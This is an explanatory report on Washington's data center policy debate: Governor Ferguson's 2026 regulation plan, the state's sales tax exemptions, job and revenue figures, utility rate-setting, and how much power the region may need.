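# Washington Governor Ferguson's Plan to Regulate Data Centers and the Call for a Moratorium

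## Data centers, electricity and utilities in Washington

On November 30, 2026, Washington Governor Bob Ferguson said he wanted his state to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country and to end its last tax break for new data centers. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Two Democratic legislators, Representative Beth Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt, joined him and plan to sponsor the rules in the session that opens in January 2027. *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (Sundberg, 2026) reported that none of the three called for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new construction. Earlier that month, *Washington groups seek three-year moratorium on new data centers* (KIRO 7, 2026) had covered the demand for one, and *More regulation, end tax breaks*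 (Ford, 2026) counted more than 100 organizations in the coalition seeking a complete pause. The two camps overlap, since Front and Centered, an environmental justice group whose July report suggests a moratorium on the largest data centers, was also a sponsor of the rally where Ferguson spoke, according to *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026).

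Much of the dispute concerns electricity and is hard to follow without knowing how much data centers use, who sells it to them and which public body can set the seller's rates.

### What a data center does

Video streaming, cloud storage, online games and AI chatbots all run on servers in data centers. A data center may be one room in an office building or an entire campus, according to *What the Data Center Boom Means for Washington Local Governments* from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's cities and counties. ProPublica reports that a large one has thousands of servers in hundreds of racks, its own electrical substation, an air or water cooling system, and backup generators.

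Data centers need cooling because chips turn the electricity they use into heat and fail if that heat isn't removed. The electricity research organization EPRI, in *Powering Intelligence* (2024), put traditional cooling at around 35 percent of a data center's electricity use.

Data centers have backup generators because their servers run day and night, and an outage stops every service that depends on them. Lauren McDonald, a Microsoft lobbyist, made this point to state senators in 2026, citing hospitals and emergency dispatch: "Everything that we rely on today really goes through a data center" (Columbia Basin Herald, *Data center regulation stalls amid tech industry pushback*, 2026). When the grid fails, batteries typically power the servers until the generators start. Most generators burn diesel. EPRI found that backup systems at most existing sites run for less than 100 hours a year,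 so they add little to a data center's total energy use, but they release exhaust on site.

AI has made new data centers bigger, mainly because training a large model requires thousands of chips to run together for weeks or months. EPRI has estimated the electricity used to train two older OpenAI models. GPT-3 took about 1,287 megawatt-hours over some 34 days, an average of roughly 1.6 megawatts. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 62,300 megawatt-hours over 100 days, an average of 26 megawatts. In *A Climate Hawk's Guide to Northwest Data Centers*, a study for the regional think tank Sightline Institute, Moore (2025) wrote that AI data centers can need more than 100 megawatts, four to ten times as much as the data centers of a few years earlier.

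The industry calls its largest data centers "hyperscale", which usually means they were built for one of the biggest cloud or AI companies. The term has no fixed threshold. A Harvard-led study, summarized in OPB's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one US state* (2026), applied it to sites with several server-filled buildings and an average capacity of 40 megawatts. The study found more than 400 of them in the United States, including 142 in Virginia and 56 in neighboring Oregon.

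### Megawatts and average megawatts

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a building uses electricity at a given moment. A megawatt-hour is the amount of electricity used at a rate of one megawatt for one hour. Utilities in the Northwest also plan in average megawatts (aMW). One average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours.

The difference matters because a data center's advertised size is normally the most it can draw, and it usually draws less. According to the Daily Herald editorial *Meeting needs for data centers, fair power rates*, a typical 100 MW center would use about 613,200 megawatt-hours a year, as much as 56,000 homes. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 70 aMW, or 70 percent of the center's capacity. The utility still needs enough wires and power plants to supply the full 100 MW, because the center may draw all of it on a cold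 evening when other customers' demand is also high.

Comparing numbers in this debate requires checking which of the two units each one uses. Forecasts of regional demand are usually given in average megawatts, while figures from developers and in bills are in plain megawatts.

### How many there are, and where

Washington has no official list of data centers. Published totals range from 81 to about 134, and one inventory of large sites lists 29.

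The highest count of data centers in Washington is 134, the tenth most of any state, according to Axios' *Washington state trails in data center growth* (2026). It comes from a report by the American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, and the Technology Councils of North America, which represents technology trade organizations. GeekWire used the research firm Baxtel's total of about 126 "data centers and related facilities", of which Microsoft owns 30. Moore gave a figure of "roughly 100" in 2025 and noted that estimates vary by source. Front and Centered counted 81, using a list it had to compile from scattered sources to compare data center locations with census tracts, according to Inside Climate News' *More Than Half of Washington State's Data Centers*. MRSC cites a July 2026 inventory of large data centers only, with 29 operating and 10 planned.

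If a data center can be a single room, the total depends heavily on how many small ones each source includes, so these numbers conflict less than they seem to. Baxtel also counts "related facilities". The count of large sites is probably the most useful for the debate over new rules, since the bill that failed in 2026 applied only to facilities using 20 MW or more. That count only roughly matches the facilities the bill covered, because MRSC gives no size threshold for "large".

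Whichever count is used, Washington is adding data centers slowly. The industry-backed report found nine planned or under construction in the state, compared with 184 in Pennsylvania, 285 in Georgia and 595 in Virginia. But a single new campus can still be a very large customer for its utility.

Most of the state's data centers are around Quincy and Wenatchee, according to the Columbia Basin Herald. Both are small cities near the Columbia River in central Washington. Quincy is in Grant County, and Microsoft broke ground there in 2006. Wenatchee is in Chelan County, and East Wenatchee, across the river in Douglas County, also has a cluster. The Seattle area has data centers too, some older than Quincy's. The Westin Building Exchange in downtown Seattle began leasing server space to technology companies in 2001, and the Centeris data center operates in Puyallup, to the south.

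### What share of the state's electricity they use

The usual estimate is that data centers use about 6 percent of Washington's electricity. The figure comes from EPRI, which estimated that they used 5,171,612 megawatt-hours in 2023, or 5.69 percent of the state's electricity. That is an average of about 590 megawatts (aMW). Inside Climate News gives the share as 6 percent of the state's "total energy", which looks like a mistake. Total energy also includes gasoline, diesel and heating gas, so data centers' share of it would be much smaller.

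EPRI's figure of 590 MW is a three-year-old estimate. Baxtel's more recent figure for the state, which GeekWire reported in early 2026, is a peak demand of 1,414 MW. If every site ran at that level all year, together they would use slightly more electricity than all of Seattle City Light's customers. Part of the gap between the two figures is the difference between average use and peak capacity. Part may also come from growth since 2023 and from the two firms counting different buildings, but no published source shows how much each factor contributes.

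The 6 percent share is a little above the national average. The 2026 update of EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, puts data centers at 4 to 5 percent of US electricity use today. The 2024 edition put their share at 11 percent in Oregon and nearly 26 percent in Virginia.

The statewide figure also doesn't show how much electricity demand varies within Washington. Moore compared utilities' sales in 2013 and 2023 and found that the state's total demand fell by 4 percent. Over the same period, demand rose by 52 percent at the Grant County public utility district, which serves Quincy, and by 74 percent in Douglas County. Data centers now use 37 percent of Grant County's energy, according to Inside Climate News (this must mean electricity).

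### Who sells the power and who sets the price

Hydroelectric dams supply roughly 60 percent of Washington's electricity, and the federal government owns most of them. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, markets the federal dams' output. Federal law requires Bonneville to sell it at cost to the Northwest's consumer-owned utilities, which belong to cities, public utility districts or their own members. Investor-owned utilities serve much of the rest of the state.

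| Seller | Examples | Who sets its rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bonneville Power Administration (mainly wholesale) | Power from the federal Columbia River dams | Bonneville itself, subject to federal review |
| Public utility districts (PUDs) | Grant, Douglas and Chelan County PUDs | Commissioners whom local voters elect |
| City utilities | Seattle City Light, Tacoma Public Utilities | City councils |
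| Investor-owned utilities | Puget Sound Energy, Avista | The company proposes; the state Utilities and Transportation Commission (UTC) decides |

The UTC, the state's utility regulator, has no power over rates in Grant, Douglas or Chelan County, where much of the industry is located. A UTC order on what data centers must pay would bind Puget Sound Energy but would not apply in Quincy. Only a law passed by the Legislature could cover every utility at once.

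The Northwest Power Act limits data centers' access to cheap federal hydropower. As Moore explains, it keeps consumer-owned utilities from using their at-cost Bonneville power to serve a new single load above 10 MW, and any major new data center is bigger than that. Utilities that own dams outright can sell the output to anyone. One of them, Grant County PUD, has sold hydropower to technology companies and bought replacement power on the wholesale market for its other needs. Much of that replacement is "unspecified" power, which nobody can trace to a particular plant and which the state assumes is about as dirty as electricity from natural gas.

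### What the state's climate laws require

The 2019 Clean Energy Transformation Act (CETA) requires every electric utility in Washington, including consumer-owned ones, to supply carbon-neutral electricity by 2030 and entirely renewable or non-emitting electricity by 2045. Under the carbon-neutral standard, a utility can still sell some fossil-fuel power if it makes up for the emissions in other ways. The same targets apply to power that data centers and other nonresidential customers buy directly on wholesale markets. If compliance pushes a utility's costs past a set level, regulators must treat it as compliant even though it has missed the target. Moore found that no Washington utility had reached that level as of May 2025.

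The 2021 Climate Commitment Act (CCA) sets a declining statewide cap on greenhouse gas emissions. Large emitters must hold an allowance for each metric ton they release, and they can trade allowances, which puts a price on pollution. The cap covers power plants in Washington and electricity imported from other states, according to the preliminary report of the Data Center Workgroup (2025), a panel that Ferguson created.

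The state assigns unspecified power 0.437 metric tons of emissions per megawatt-hour. A 100 MW data center using 613,200 megawatt-hours a year, all of it unspecified, would account for about 268,000 metric tons a year, more than ten times the level at which the CCA begins to apply to an electric utility (25,000 metric tons).

Utilities do not pay for most of this, however, because the state gives them free allowances to protect households from higher bills. The state bases the number of allowances on forecasts of the power each utility will need, including power for data centers, so a utility that expects more data centers can expect more free allowances. The failed 2026 bill would have ended this arrangement for data center load starting in 2028.

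### How a bill passes in Olympia

Washington's Legislature has a House of 98 members and a Senate of 49. A bill can start in either chamber, where a policy committee holds a hearing and votes on it. If the bill would cost or raise public money, it also goes to a fiscal committee. The rules committee then decides whether it reaches the floor, where it needs a majority of all members, which is 50 votes in the House or 25 in the Senate. The other chamber then repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the two must agree on a single version before the governor can sign or veto it.

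Each stage has a deadline, known as a cutoff, and a bill that misses one is normally dead for the session. Most bills fail this way, without any recorded vote against them. House Bill 2515, Doglio's data center bill, passed the House in February 2026 with 51 votes and died weeks later at the Senate's fiscal committee cutoff.

Washington's regular legislative session lasts 60 days in even-numbered years and 105 days in odd-numbered years. Legislators write the state's two-year budget during the longer session. Ferguson intends to include the end of the tax break in his 2027–2029 budget proposal, but only the Legislature can change the tax law. Bills that stall in an odd-numbered year carry over to the next year's short session, but they expire when a newly elected Legislature takes over, as one will in January. House Bill 2515 therefore will not carry over, and its sponsors must introduce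 a new bill. The next session runs from January 11 to late April 2027, according to Santos (2026) in *Washington state sets its sights on data centers*.

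## How tax breaks and cheap hydropower drew data centers, 2006 to 2026

Ferguson wants to end the remaining part of a sales tax exemption that the Legislature created for rural data centers in 2010. By 2007, Yahoo, Intuit and Ask.com had already joined Microsoft in bringing data centers to Grant County, which had two large hydroelectric dams and some of the cheapest power in the country.

The companies seem to have counted on Washington's tax break for manufacturers as well as on cheap power. In December 2007 the state attorney general agreed with the Department of Revenue that data centers did not qualify for the tax break, because they made no product for sale. Microsoft and Yahoo stopped construction, according to the *2016 Tax Preference Performance Reviews* (2017) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC), a panel of legislators whose staff audit state programs.

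Governor Christine Gregoire proposed a partial refund of the tax on replacement servers in 2008, but the bill failed. Yahoo warned legislators that it might move its data centers to Oregon, which has no sales tax. In 2009 Microsoft announced it was moving the servers for Azure, its cloud service, out of Washington and cited "local tax laws", as ProPublica and The Seattle Times later reported. The next year legislators passed the exemption with only six votes against it.

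### What the exemption covers

Washington's state sales tax is 6.5 percent. Local taxes add an average of 2.1 percent where data centers are located, according to the Washington Office of Financial Management's *Multiple Agency Fiscal Note Summary* (2026), the official revenue estimate for a later tax bill. A company that buys $100 million of servers would normally owe about $8.6 million. Buying them in Oregon wouldn't avoid the tax, because Washington charges a matching "use tax" on goods that a buyer brings in from elsewhere.

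The 2010 law waived both taxes on a data center's original and replacement servers and on electrical equipment such as generators and wiring. It also waived the tax on the labor for installing this equipment. Everything else stayed taxable, including the building's shell and cooling system, according to the Data Center Workgroup's *Preliminary Report* (2025). Data centers also pay ordinary property tax in Washington, while Oregon, Ohio, Georgia and Indiana offer them property tax breaks.

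To use the exemption, an owner needs a certificate from the Department of Revenue and at least 20,000 square feet of space for working servers. The owner then has six years to create a minimum number of well-paid jobs or must repay the tax.

Some tax specialists say the exemption is not a subsidy. Most states exempt manufacturers' machinery from sales tax, generally without requiring them to promise jobs in return. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that servers should get the same treatment as a normal feature of a well-designed sales tax. On this view, the state has given nothing away because the tax should never have applied. That is a reasonable position on tax design, but Washington's legislators promoted the exemption as a way to bring jobs and investment to poor rural counties, so it is fair to judge it by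 how much of each it brought.

### Looser terms, and a vetoed study

The original law required each data center to have 35 permanent jobs that paid at least 150 percent of the local average income. A month later the Legislature let owners choose a lower target, three jobs for every 20,000 square feet of server space. A data center with 100,000 square feet of servers now needed 15 jobs instead of 35, and security and maintenance contractors counted toward the total.

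The Legislature extended the exemption in 2012 and again in 2015. The 2015 law said the exemption's new purpose was to increase investment in rural data center construction, and that legislators intended to continue it if it enlarged the rural tax base. Matt Gardner of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank that favors higher corporate taxes, told ProPublica that almost any building would pass that test because it would have some value.

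In 2022 the Washington State Legislature expanded its tax breaks for data centers. The new law keeps the rural exemption open to new applicants until July 2036 and ends it in 2048, according to the Legislature's *ESHB 1846 House Bill Report*. It also created a separate exemption for counties with more than 800,000 people (King, Pierce and Snohomish, the counties around Seattle and Tacoma) and lowered the wage requirement for new projects to 125 percent of average income. Construction unions supported the bill because it required builders to sign labor agreements on pay and working conditions, and all but one Democrat voted for it.

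Governor Jay Inslee signed the tax breaks into law but vetoed a study, ordered by the same bill, of how much power data centers used. His office later said the study would have duplicated the work of regional power planners (Ramadan and Brownstone, 2025, *Washington Governor Orders Team to Study Data Centers’ Impact on Energy Use*). He gave much the same reason for vetoing a study of the electric grid in that year's budget (Washington Research Council, *Gov. Inslee’s budget vetoes will not have a significant fiscal impact*).

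The regional planners published forecasts of data center demand for the Pacific Northwest as a whole, but Ramadan and Brownstone found that three years after the veto no public agency had assessed demand in Washington alone. This is probably one reason the usual estimate of data centers' share of the state's electricity comes from EPRI instead of a state agency.

### The 2024 investigation

A 2024 investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times found that nobody outside a few government offices could know how many jobs the tax break had created at any data center. State law barred the Department of Revenue from releasing the information it used to decide who qualified. The department had checked hiring by 26 recipients, but it would not name them or say whether any had fallen short.

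The numbers the department did publish were of little use. Its report for 2022 credited 22 recipients with 108,320 jobs because it counted everyone those companies employed in Washington, including all 70,379 Microsoft employees. Microsoft told the reporters that 417 people worked in its Washington data centers. The company saved almost $68.4 million in tax on those data centers in 2023, or about $164,000 per job. It had received more than 65 percent of all the savings since 2018.

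The reporters also found that JLARC had canceled a review of the rural exemption and might not do one until 2034. Its only published audit was from January 2017. Ferguson created his workgroup in February 2025, a few weeks after taking office, and put the tax exemptions on its agenda.

### What the state gave up

Data center owners and tenants reported saving about $584 million from 2012 through 2023, including more than $118 million in 2023, according to the Data Center Workgroup. ProPublica put the total for 2018 through 2023 at $474 million, which leaves about $110 million for 2012 through 2017.

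That $110 million is probably too low. JLARC's 2017 audit estimated savings of about $155 million for fiscal years 2015 to 2017 alone. That estimate may be too high, but companies did not have to report how much they saved until July 2015, and the audit warned that earlier records were incomplete. So the true total since 2010 is likely more than $584 million.

The auditors also calculated a cost of $205,000 per job per year. They divided the amount they expected the exemption to save companies, an average of $53.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, by the 260 jobs the recipients together would have to create, based on the floor area of each data center. The 260 jobs were the legal minimum, and it was too early to know whether the companies would meet it. Reports from 13 recipients showed a total of between 70 and 127 qualifying jobs, excluding contractors, against a combined target of 111.

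JLARC still recommended keeping the exemption, because the Legislature had asked for a larger rural tax base and was getting one. The citizen commission that oversees these reviews agreed but advised the Legislature to check periodically whether the benefits exceeded the cost.

JLARC's review of the newer urban exemption was much less favorable. Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas (2026) estimated in *2026 tax preference review* that the exemption saved companies $42.4 million from 2023 to 2026. Those companies reported adding 53 family-wage jobs (permanent full-time jobs that meet the law's pay and health coverage standards) and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. Because every project was a refurbishment rather than a new data center, the legislative auditor advised letting the exemption expire. The state will stop issuing urban certificates in July 2028, and the exemption ends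 completely ten years later.

The $42.4 million comes to $800,000 per permanent job over the four years. At a hearing on December 2, 2026, Whitaker said the investments would probably have happened without the exemption, according to Focal News' *Washington Data Center Tax Break Delivered 53 Jobs for $42 Million* (2026). The Department of Revenue had not yet verified the companies' job numbers.

Centeris, which runs a data center in Puyallup, told the workgroup that its property went from vacant to full because of the 2022 exemption. The 21-month project employed 130 union electricians, and the owner has invested $200 million since 2024. Centeris employs 21 people full time, along with 45 union workers who keep the site running. The company has an interest in crediting a tax break it wants to keep, but the auditor's doubts about the program as a whole don't show that Centeris is wrong about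 this project.

### Comparing the job counts

The published job counts range from 53 to more than 100,000 because they count different things.

| Jobs | What the number measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Permanent jobs that users of the urban exemption say they added | Whitaker and colleagues |
| 260 | The minimum that recipients of the rural exemption had to create, as of the 2017 audit | JLARC |
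| 417 | Microsoft's own employees in its Washington data centers, 2024 | ProPublica |
| About 900 | Jobs that data centers have directly created in Quincy | Data Center Workgroup |
| 8,990 | Direct jobs in the whole Washington industry in 2023, as estimated by the consultancy PwC | Data Center Workgroup |
| 108,320 | Everyone in Washington who worked for a recipient company in 2022 | ProPublica |

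The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, commissioned the PwC study. The study's estimate is ten times the Quincy count, although Quincy has the state's best-known cluster. Part of the gap must come from data centers elsewhere, including those that never used the exemption. PwC may also have defined the industry more broadly. Its larger total of 47,960 also includes jobs at suppliers and at the businesses where data center workers spend their pay.

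Opponents of the exemption cite the smallest rural job count. Action Network's campaign letter *Washington Legislature* claims that the state gave up $584 million from 2012 to 2023, "creating just 260 jobs statewide, at up to $205,000 per job." Dividing $584 million by 260 gives about $2.25 million per job, or $187,000 per job per year over the twelve years. The letter's $205,000 is close to the second figure only because both are yearly. The letter also treats the legal minimum from 2017 as the actual number of jobs. Quincy alone has about 900 jobs, so the real number is clearly higher and the cost per job lower.

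A cost per job also leaves out the jobs the state could have supported with the money. JLARC used an economic model to estimate that $55 million a year in additional government spending would support 1,057 jobs, about half of them in the private sector. To match this, each of the 260 data center jobs would have to support roughly three others. In the model, each direct job in data processing and related services meant 4.5 jobs in total. At that rate, the 260 jobs would bring the total to 1,170, slightly more than the government spending would support. But the auditors could not tell how well that broad category represented data centers, and the calculation assumes that all 260 jobs resulted from the exemption.

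### What Quincy gained

The clearest benefit is in Quincy's property taxes. In 2006 the ten largest taxpayers in Grant County had property worth $313 million and paid $4.2 million in tax. By 2025 the top ten had property worth $6.1 billion and paid $54.3 million. Seven of the ten were data centers, six of them in Quincy.

With so much more property to tax, Quincy could lower its levy rate from $3.12 per $1,000 of assessed value in 2006 to about $0.88 in 2025. On a $300,000 home, that change would cut the city's part of the annual property tax bill from $936 to about $263.

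A family's saving is probably smaller, because a home worth $300,000 today was worth less in 2006 and its owner paid less than $936 then. Rising home values also enlarge the tax base and push the rate down, so data centers may not explain the entire drop. The city levy is only one part of a property tax bill, which also includes levies for schools and other services.

Quincy, a town of roughly 8,500 people, spent heavily on public works over the same period. The workgroup lists a new wastewater treatment plant, a city hall, a fire station, a hospital and a high school, some of which voters approved separately. Sidewalks now line about 80 percent of the city's streets, up from about 5 percent. These improvements help explain why local officials in central Washington defend the industry.

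The state's general budget bears most of the cost. For fiscal year 2016, JLARC estimated that the exemption saved companies $45.2 million in state sales tax, while data centers paid $4.2 million in state property tax. Local governments gave up $12.1 million in sales tax but received $17.7 million in property tax. A Quincy official and a state budget writer can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the exemption is worthwhile.

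### Would the data centers have come anyway?

The exemption costs the state money only on data centers that would have come without it. If a company would otherwise have built in Oregon, Washington loses no sales tax and gains the property tax. JLARC applied this reasoning in a break-even test, using its 2016 estimates of $57.4 million in forgone sales tax and $21.9 million in property tax, state and local combined.

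Let *p* be the share of data center investment that the exemption caused. The sales tax lost is 57.4 × (1 − *p*), and the property tax gained is 21.9 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 57.4 / (57.4 + 21.9), or about 72 percent. Below that share, taxpayers lose money. This calculation favors the exemption because it counts all the property tax from data centers as new revenue, though some of it replaces tax that other owners would have paid, which is how Quincy's rate came down.

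JLARC could not find an objective way to measure how much of Washington's data center investment depended on the exemption. Supporters of the exemption point to audits in Virginia and Georgia, which both concluded that up to 90 percent of data center investment would not have happened without the incentives. If 90 percent applied in Washington, the state and its local governments would have come out about $14 million ahead in 2016.

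There are good reasons to doubt that the "up to 90 percent" figure applies to Quincy, because it is the top of a range and because Virginia and Georgia don't have Quincy's power prices. JLARC cited a 2015 comparison of 30 markets by the real estate firm CBRE, which found that electricity made up 13 percent of a data center's cost on average but only 7 percent in Quincy, where power cost the least in the country. CBRE assumed that servers cost the same everywhere, so its numbers allow a rough comparison. Cheap power saved a Quincy data center about 7 percent of the average project's total cost. Sales tax on its servers would have added back about 3 percent, or somewhat more with the tax on electrical equipment. By this estimate, hydropower was worth about twice as much as the server exemption.

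Greg LeRoy of Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, made the same argument to ProPublica: "If you've got cheap hydropower, you're going to get a lot of data centers." He called tax breaks "pocket lint" when a company decides where to build.

The main problem with this argument is Oregon, which borders the same river, has no sales tax and also offers property tax breaks. A company could get cheap power in either state, so a 3 percent difference might well decide where it builds. When Washington's exemption lapsed from July 2011 to March 2012, several technology companies built or expanded in Oregon. This suggests that the exemption mattered, though some of them may have already planned to build there.

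The evidence does not support using the 90 percent figure for Washington, nor does it show that the exemption was unnecessary. Power prices from 2015 are also a poor guide to a future in which utilities have much less cheap hydropower to offer. As new data centers save less on power, the tax difference with Oregon will matter more. The Data Center Coalition's Khara Boender told Santos that losing the remaining exemption "could significantly impact Washington's ability to compete" for investment.

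### Senate Bill 6231

The Legislature cut back both exemptions in March 2026, mainly because it needed the money. Ferguson's budget office requested Senate Bill 6231, and the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6231* (2026) gave its purpose as raising revenue "to maintain essential state services". Ford's *Data center tax break close to getting zapped by Washington Legislature* (2026) reported that the House Finance Committee approved it 8 to 6. It passed the Legislature on the last night of the session, after rumors that Democrats might not have enough votes. According to the Everett Post, Ferguson told reporters that he "would have been deeply concerned" if it had failed, since the budget relied on the revenue.

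Since July 1, 2026, data centers have had to pay sales tax on replacement servers. The law also ended the exemption for refurbishing existing data centers, even for owners who already held a refurbishment certificate. New data centers still pay no sales tax on their first set of servers, their electrical equipment, or the labor to install them.

The Washington Office of Financial Management attributed about 70 percent of companies' reported savings from the tax break to replacement servers. Operators typically replace equipment every three to five years, according to GeekWire (2026), and the exemption on replacements could last for 12 years after a data center opened, so an owner could fill the same building with tax-free servers several times.

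Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition called the law a "self-inflicted hit to the state's economy". House Republicans argued that the Legislature could have balanced the budget by trimming new spending instead.

### Making sense of the revenue figures

News stories and officials have estimated that Senate Bill 6231 will raise between $50 million and $63 million a year. The official estimate is $63.1 million in state revenue for fiscal year 2027 (July 2026 to June 2027). That covers only 11 months of collections because the state receives the tax a month late. The estimate rises to $70.9 million in 2028 and $79.7 million in 2031. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* reports that Ferguson's office has used a round figure of $60 million a year.

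The $50 million figure is probably an average. Official estimates total $207 million through fiscal year 2029, which the Everett Post reported as $200 million over four years, or about $50 million a year. The law brings in nothing in the first of those years, so the average understates its annual revenue after that.

Ferguson's estimate for ending the rest of the exemption, more than $25 million a year, also fits. If replacement servers were 70 percent of the savings, the remaining 30 percent can be worked out from the official estimate for 2028:

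| Fiscal year 2028, in millions | State | Local | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now taxable under Senate Bill 6231 | $70.9 | $22.7 | $93.6 |
| Still exempt (derived) | $30.4 | $9.7 | $40.1 |
| Whole exemption before the law (derived) | $101.3 | $32.4 | $133.7 |

The state's share of the remaining exemption is about $30 million, consistent with "more than $25 million". The total of about $134 million is also a plausible increase from the $118 million that companies reported for 2023.

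Representative Gerry Pollet, who chairs JLARC, said in December 2026 that the rural exemption would cost $89 million in fiscal year 2027. If Ferguson's $25 million figure is right, that is far too much for what remains of the exemption. Pollet may have used an estimate from before Senate Bill 6231 passed, since $89 million is close to what the state would have lost that year without the law (about $90 million by the same method).

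The other is a figure of almost $200 million for the tax breaks companies received in 2025. It may be a mix-up with the four-year estimate for Senate Bill 6231. At least one person who testified for the bill seems to have made that mistake. According to the Washington State Legislature's summary of the House hearing, supporters said the bill would raise about $200 million "this year".

Companies may also really have saved that much, because they bought far more servers for AI than the state expected. In that case, the official estimates are much too low. By the same 70/30 split, Senate Bill 6231 would raise about $106 million a year for the state, and ending the remaining exemption about $45 million. Nothing published so far shows which explanation is right.

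Even the $25 million estimate depends on a few projects. The Department of Revenue expects to issue only three certificates for new rural data centers and one for an urban site between mid-2026 and mid-2031. One campus that bought $1 billion of servers would save $65 million in state sales tax, more than twice Ferguson's estimate for a year.

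## The governor's workgroup of 2025 and the question of who pays for new power

In Executive Order 25-05, signed on February 3, 2025, Ferguson asked his workgroup to study taxes as well as data centers' energy use and their effects on jobs and the environment. Seven of the workgroup's eight recommendations deal mainly with electricity. Nearly everyone involved, including the industry, said that data centers should pay the full cost of serving them, but they disagreed about whether data centers already do and which costs count.

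### The members and their report

Ferguson put the Department of Revenue in charge of the workgroup and said it would "help us balance industry growth, tax revenue needs, energy constraints and sustainability", according to *Governor Bob Ferguson signs Executive Order establishing a data center workgroup*, from the Washington Governor's Office. His office chose 33 members, including state agency officials, four utilities (Puget Sound Energy, Avista, and the Chelan and Grant County PUDs), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Data Center Coalition, several unions, and environmental groups such as The Nature Conservancy and Front and Centered. The Yakama Nation was the only tribal government to take part, and it wrote its own report. Four legislators attended without a vote.

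The Data Center Workgroup first met in May 2025. Over the next several months it received more than 1,000 public comments and adopted 31 findings and eight recommendations, which it published in a preliminary report on December 1. The state promised a final report after consulting with tribes. It had still not finished that consultation in August 2026, according to MRSC, and no final report seems to have come out since.

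A recommendation needed only a majority of the members present, so the eight that passed don't represent a consensus. Chelan County PUD opposed six of them.

Recommendation 2, the most important for electricity bills, is that the state should require the UTC and consumer-owned utilities to write model tariffs or contracts for a new class of very large customers. These customers would pay to connect to the grid and for any power plants, transmission lines or local wires the utility needs to serve them, including equipment left behind if they leave. The workgroup did not say how many megawatts would make a customer "very large".

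Other recommendations would reward data centers for cutting their electricity use when supply is short, create a state body to help build transmission lines, and speed up permits for clean power. Another would let large customers buy their own power instead of relying on the local utility.

### The recommendation that failed

The workgroup voted down one of its nine draft recommendations, 12 to 11. It would have opened the data center sales tax exemption to every county, including the six that could not use it (Benton, Clark, Kitsap, Spokane, Thurston and Whatcom). In return for the tax break, companies would have had to add clean power. They could have built some of it themselves, signed a contract to buy power from a new plant, or paid toward transmission or other grid capacity. Companies that did more might have received a longer or larger exemption.

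The draft combined the two changes, so it lost votes from members who wanted only the wider exemption and from others who wanted only the clean power requirement. Nickelsburg (2025) reported in *Should Washington's data centers generate their own clean energy* that Zachariah Baker of the NW Energy Coalition, a regional clean energy alliance, supported the requirement but voted no because of the wider exemption. The draft would have passed with his vote, so the result doesn't show that a majority opposed the clean power requirement.

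Baker, Front and Centered and The Nature Conservancy urged the state in a joint statement to include the requirement in future rules. Some members had objected that the draft was too vague, but UTC chair Brian Rybarik wrote that "lack of detail now is not a reason to abandon the concept".

The Department of Ecology regretted the loss because several developers had shown it plans to run data centers mainly on their own fossil fuel plants, since the grid could not deliver enough power soon. Very few planned to use clean energy over the next five years. The CCA would put a price on these plants' emissions, but Baker, in *Reflections on the Data Center Workgroup*, wrote that it may be unclear whether CETA's clean energy targets apply when a data center generates its own power. He said the workgroup refused to discuss this in depth.

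### How much power the region may need

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, which plans the power supply for Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana, has projected that data centers and computer chip factories could add 2,200 average megawatts (aMW) of demand in the region by 2030. Its high forecast is about 4,800 aMW by 2030 and 6,500 by 2046. Seattle uses about 1,000 aMW, so Baker described the growth to Nickelsburg as "two to four new potential Seattles", though the high forecast for 2030 is closer to five.

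If the new sites ran at 70 percent of capacity on average, utilities would have to plan for a combined peak demand of about 3,100 to 6,900 MW.

The Council's 2,200 aMW forecast roughly continues recent trends, and its lower forecast assumes that growth slows. The high forecast reflects what utilities and Bonneville expect. Their expectations depend partly on developers' requests for power, which are a poor guide to what developers will build.

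A developer planning one data center can ask several utilities for power and then choose the one with the best terms or the earliest connection. Baker calls this "forum shopping" and wrote that the workgroup heard some companies were doing it. If each utility counts the request, the regional forecast includes the same data center several times. Other developers may apply just to find out how long they would have to wait. The workgroup found that developers need a way to get this information without making a formal request.

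Utility rules can affect how much power applicants request. Requests in Grant County PUD's queue fell from 3,000 MW to 2,300 MW, a 23 percent drop, after the PUD discussed changing its policy, according to the Yakama Nation's report to the workgroup. At 70 percent use, the remaining requests would still amount to about 1,600 aMW, well over Seattle's electricity use.

A utility that overestimates demand may spend money on lines and power plants that nobody needs, and one that underestimates it may run short and have to buy power in an emergency. The workgroup considered underestimating the worse mistake. It recommended setting common standards for when a project is ready to enter the queue and requiring developers to disclose duplicate requests.

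The Data Center Coalition opposed the disclosure requirement, arguing that it would expose confidential business plans and might not make forecasts more accurate. Matt Hepner, an electricians' union official and East Wenatchee council member, suggested charging developers application fees that would be refunded only if their projects made progress. The fees would discourage speculative requests without requiring companies to reveal where else they had applied.

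### How a new data center changes other customers' bills

A utility sets its rates to recover its costs from its customers. A new data center increases those costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity and helps pay for equipment the utility already has. Other customers' bills can therefore go up or down.

An imaginary utility sells 4 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. It spends $200 million on wires, substations and other fixed costs, and $120 million on power at $30 per MWh. Its average price is $320 million divided by 4 million MWh, or $80 per MWh. Then a 100 MW data center opens, buys 613,200 MWh a year and pays the same average price as every other customer.

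| Cost of serving the data center, per MWh | New average price, per MWh | Yearly bill of a household using 11 MWh |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (spare power, no new equipment) | $73.35 | $73 lower |
| $80 | $80.00 | No change |
| $110 (new power and new equipment) | $83.99 | $44 higher |

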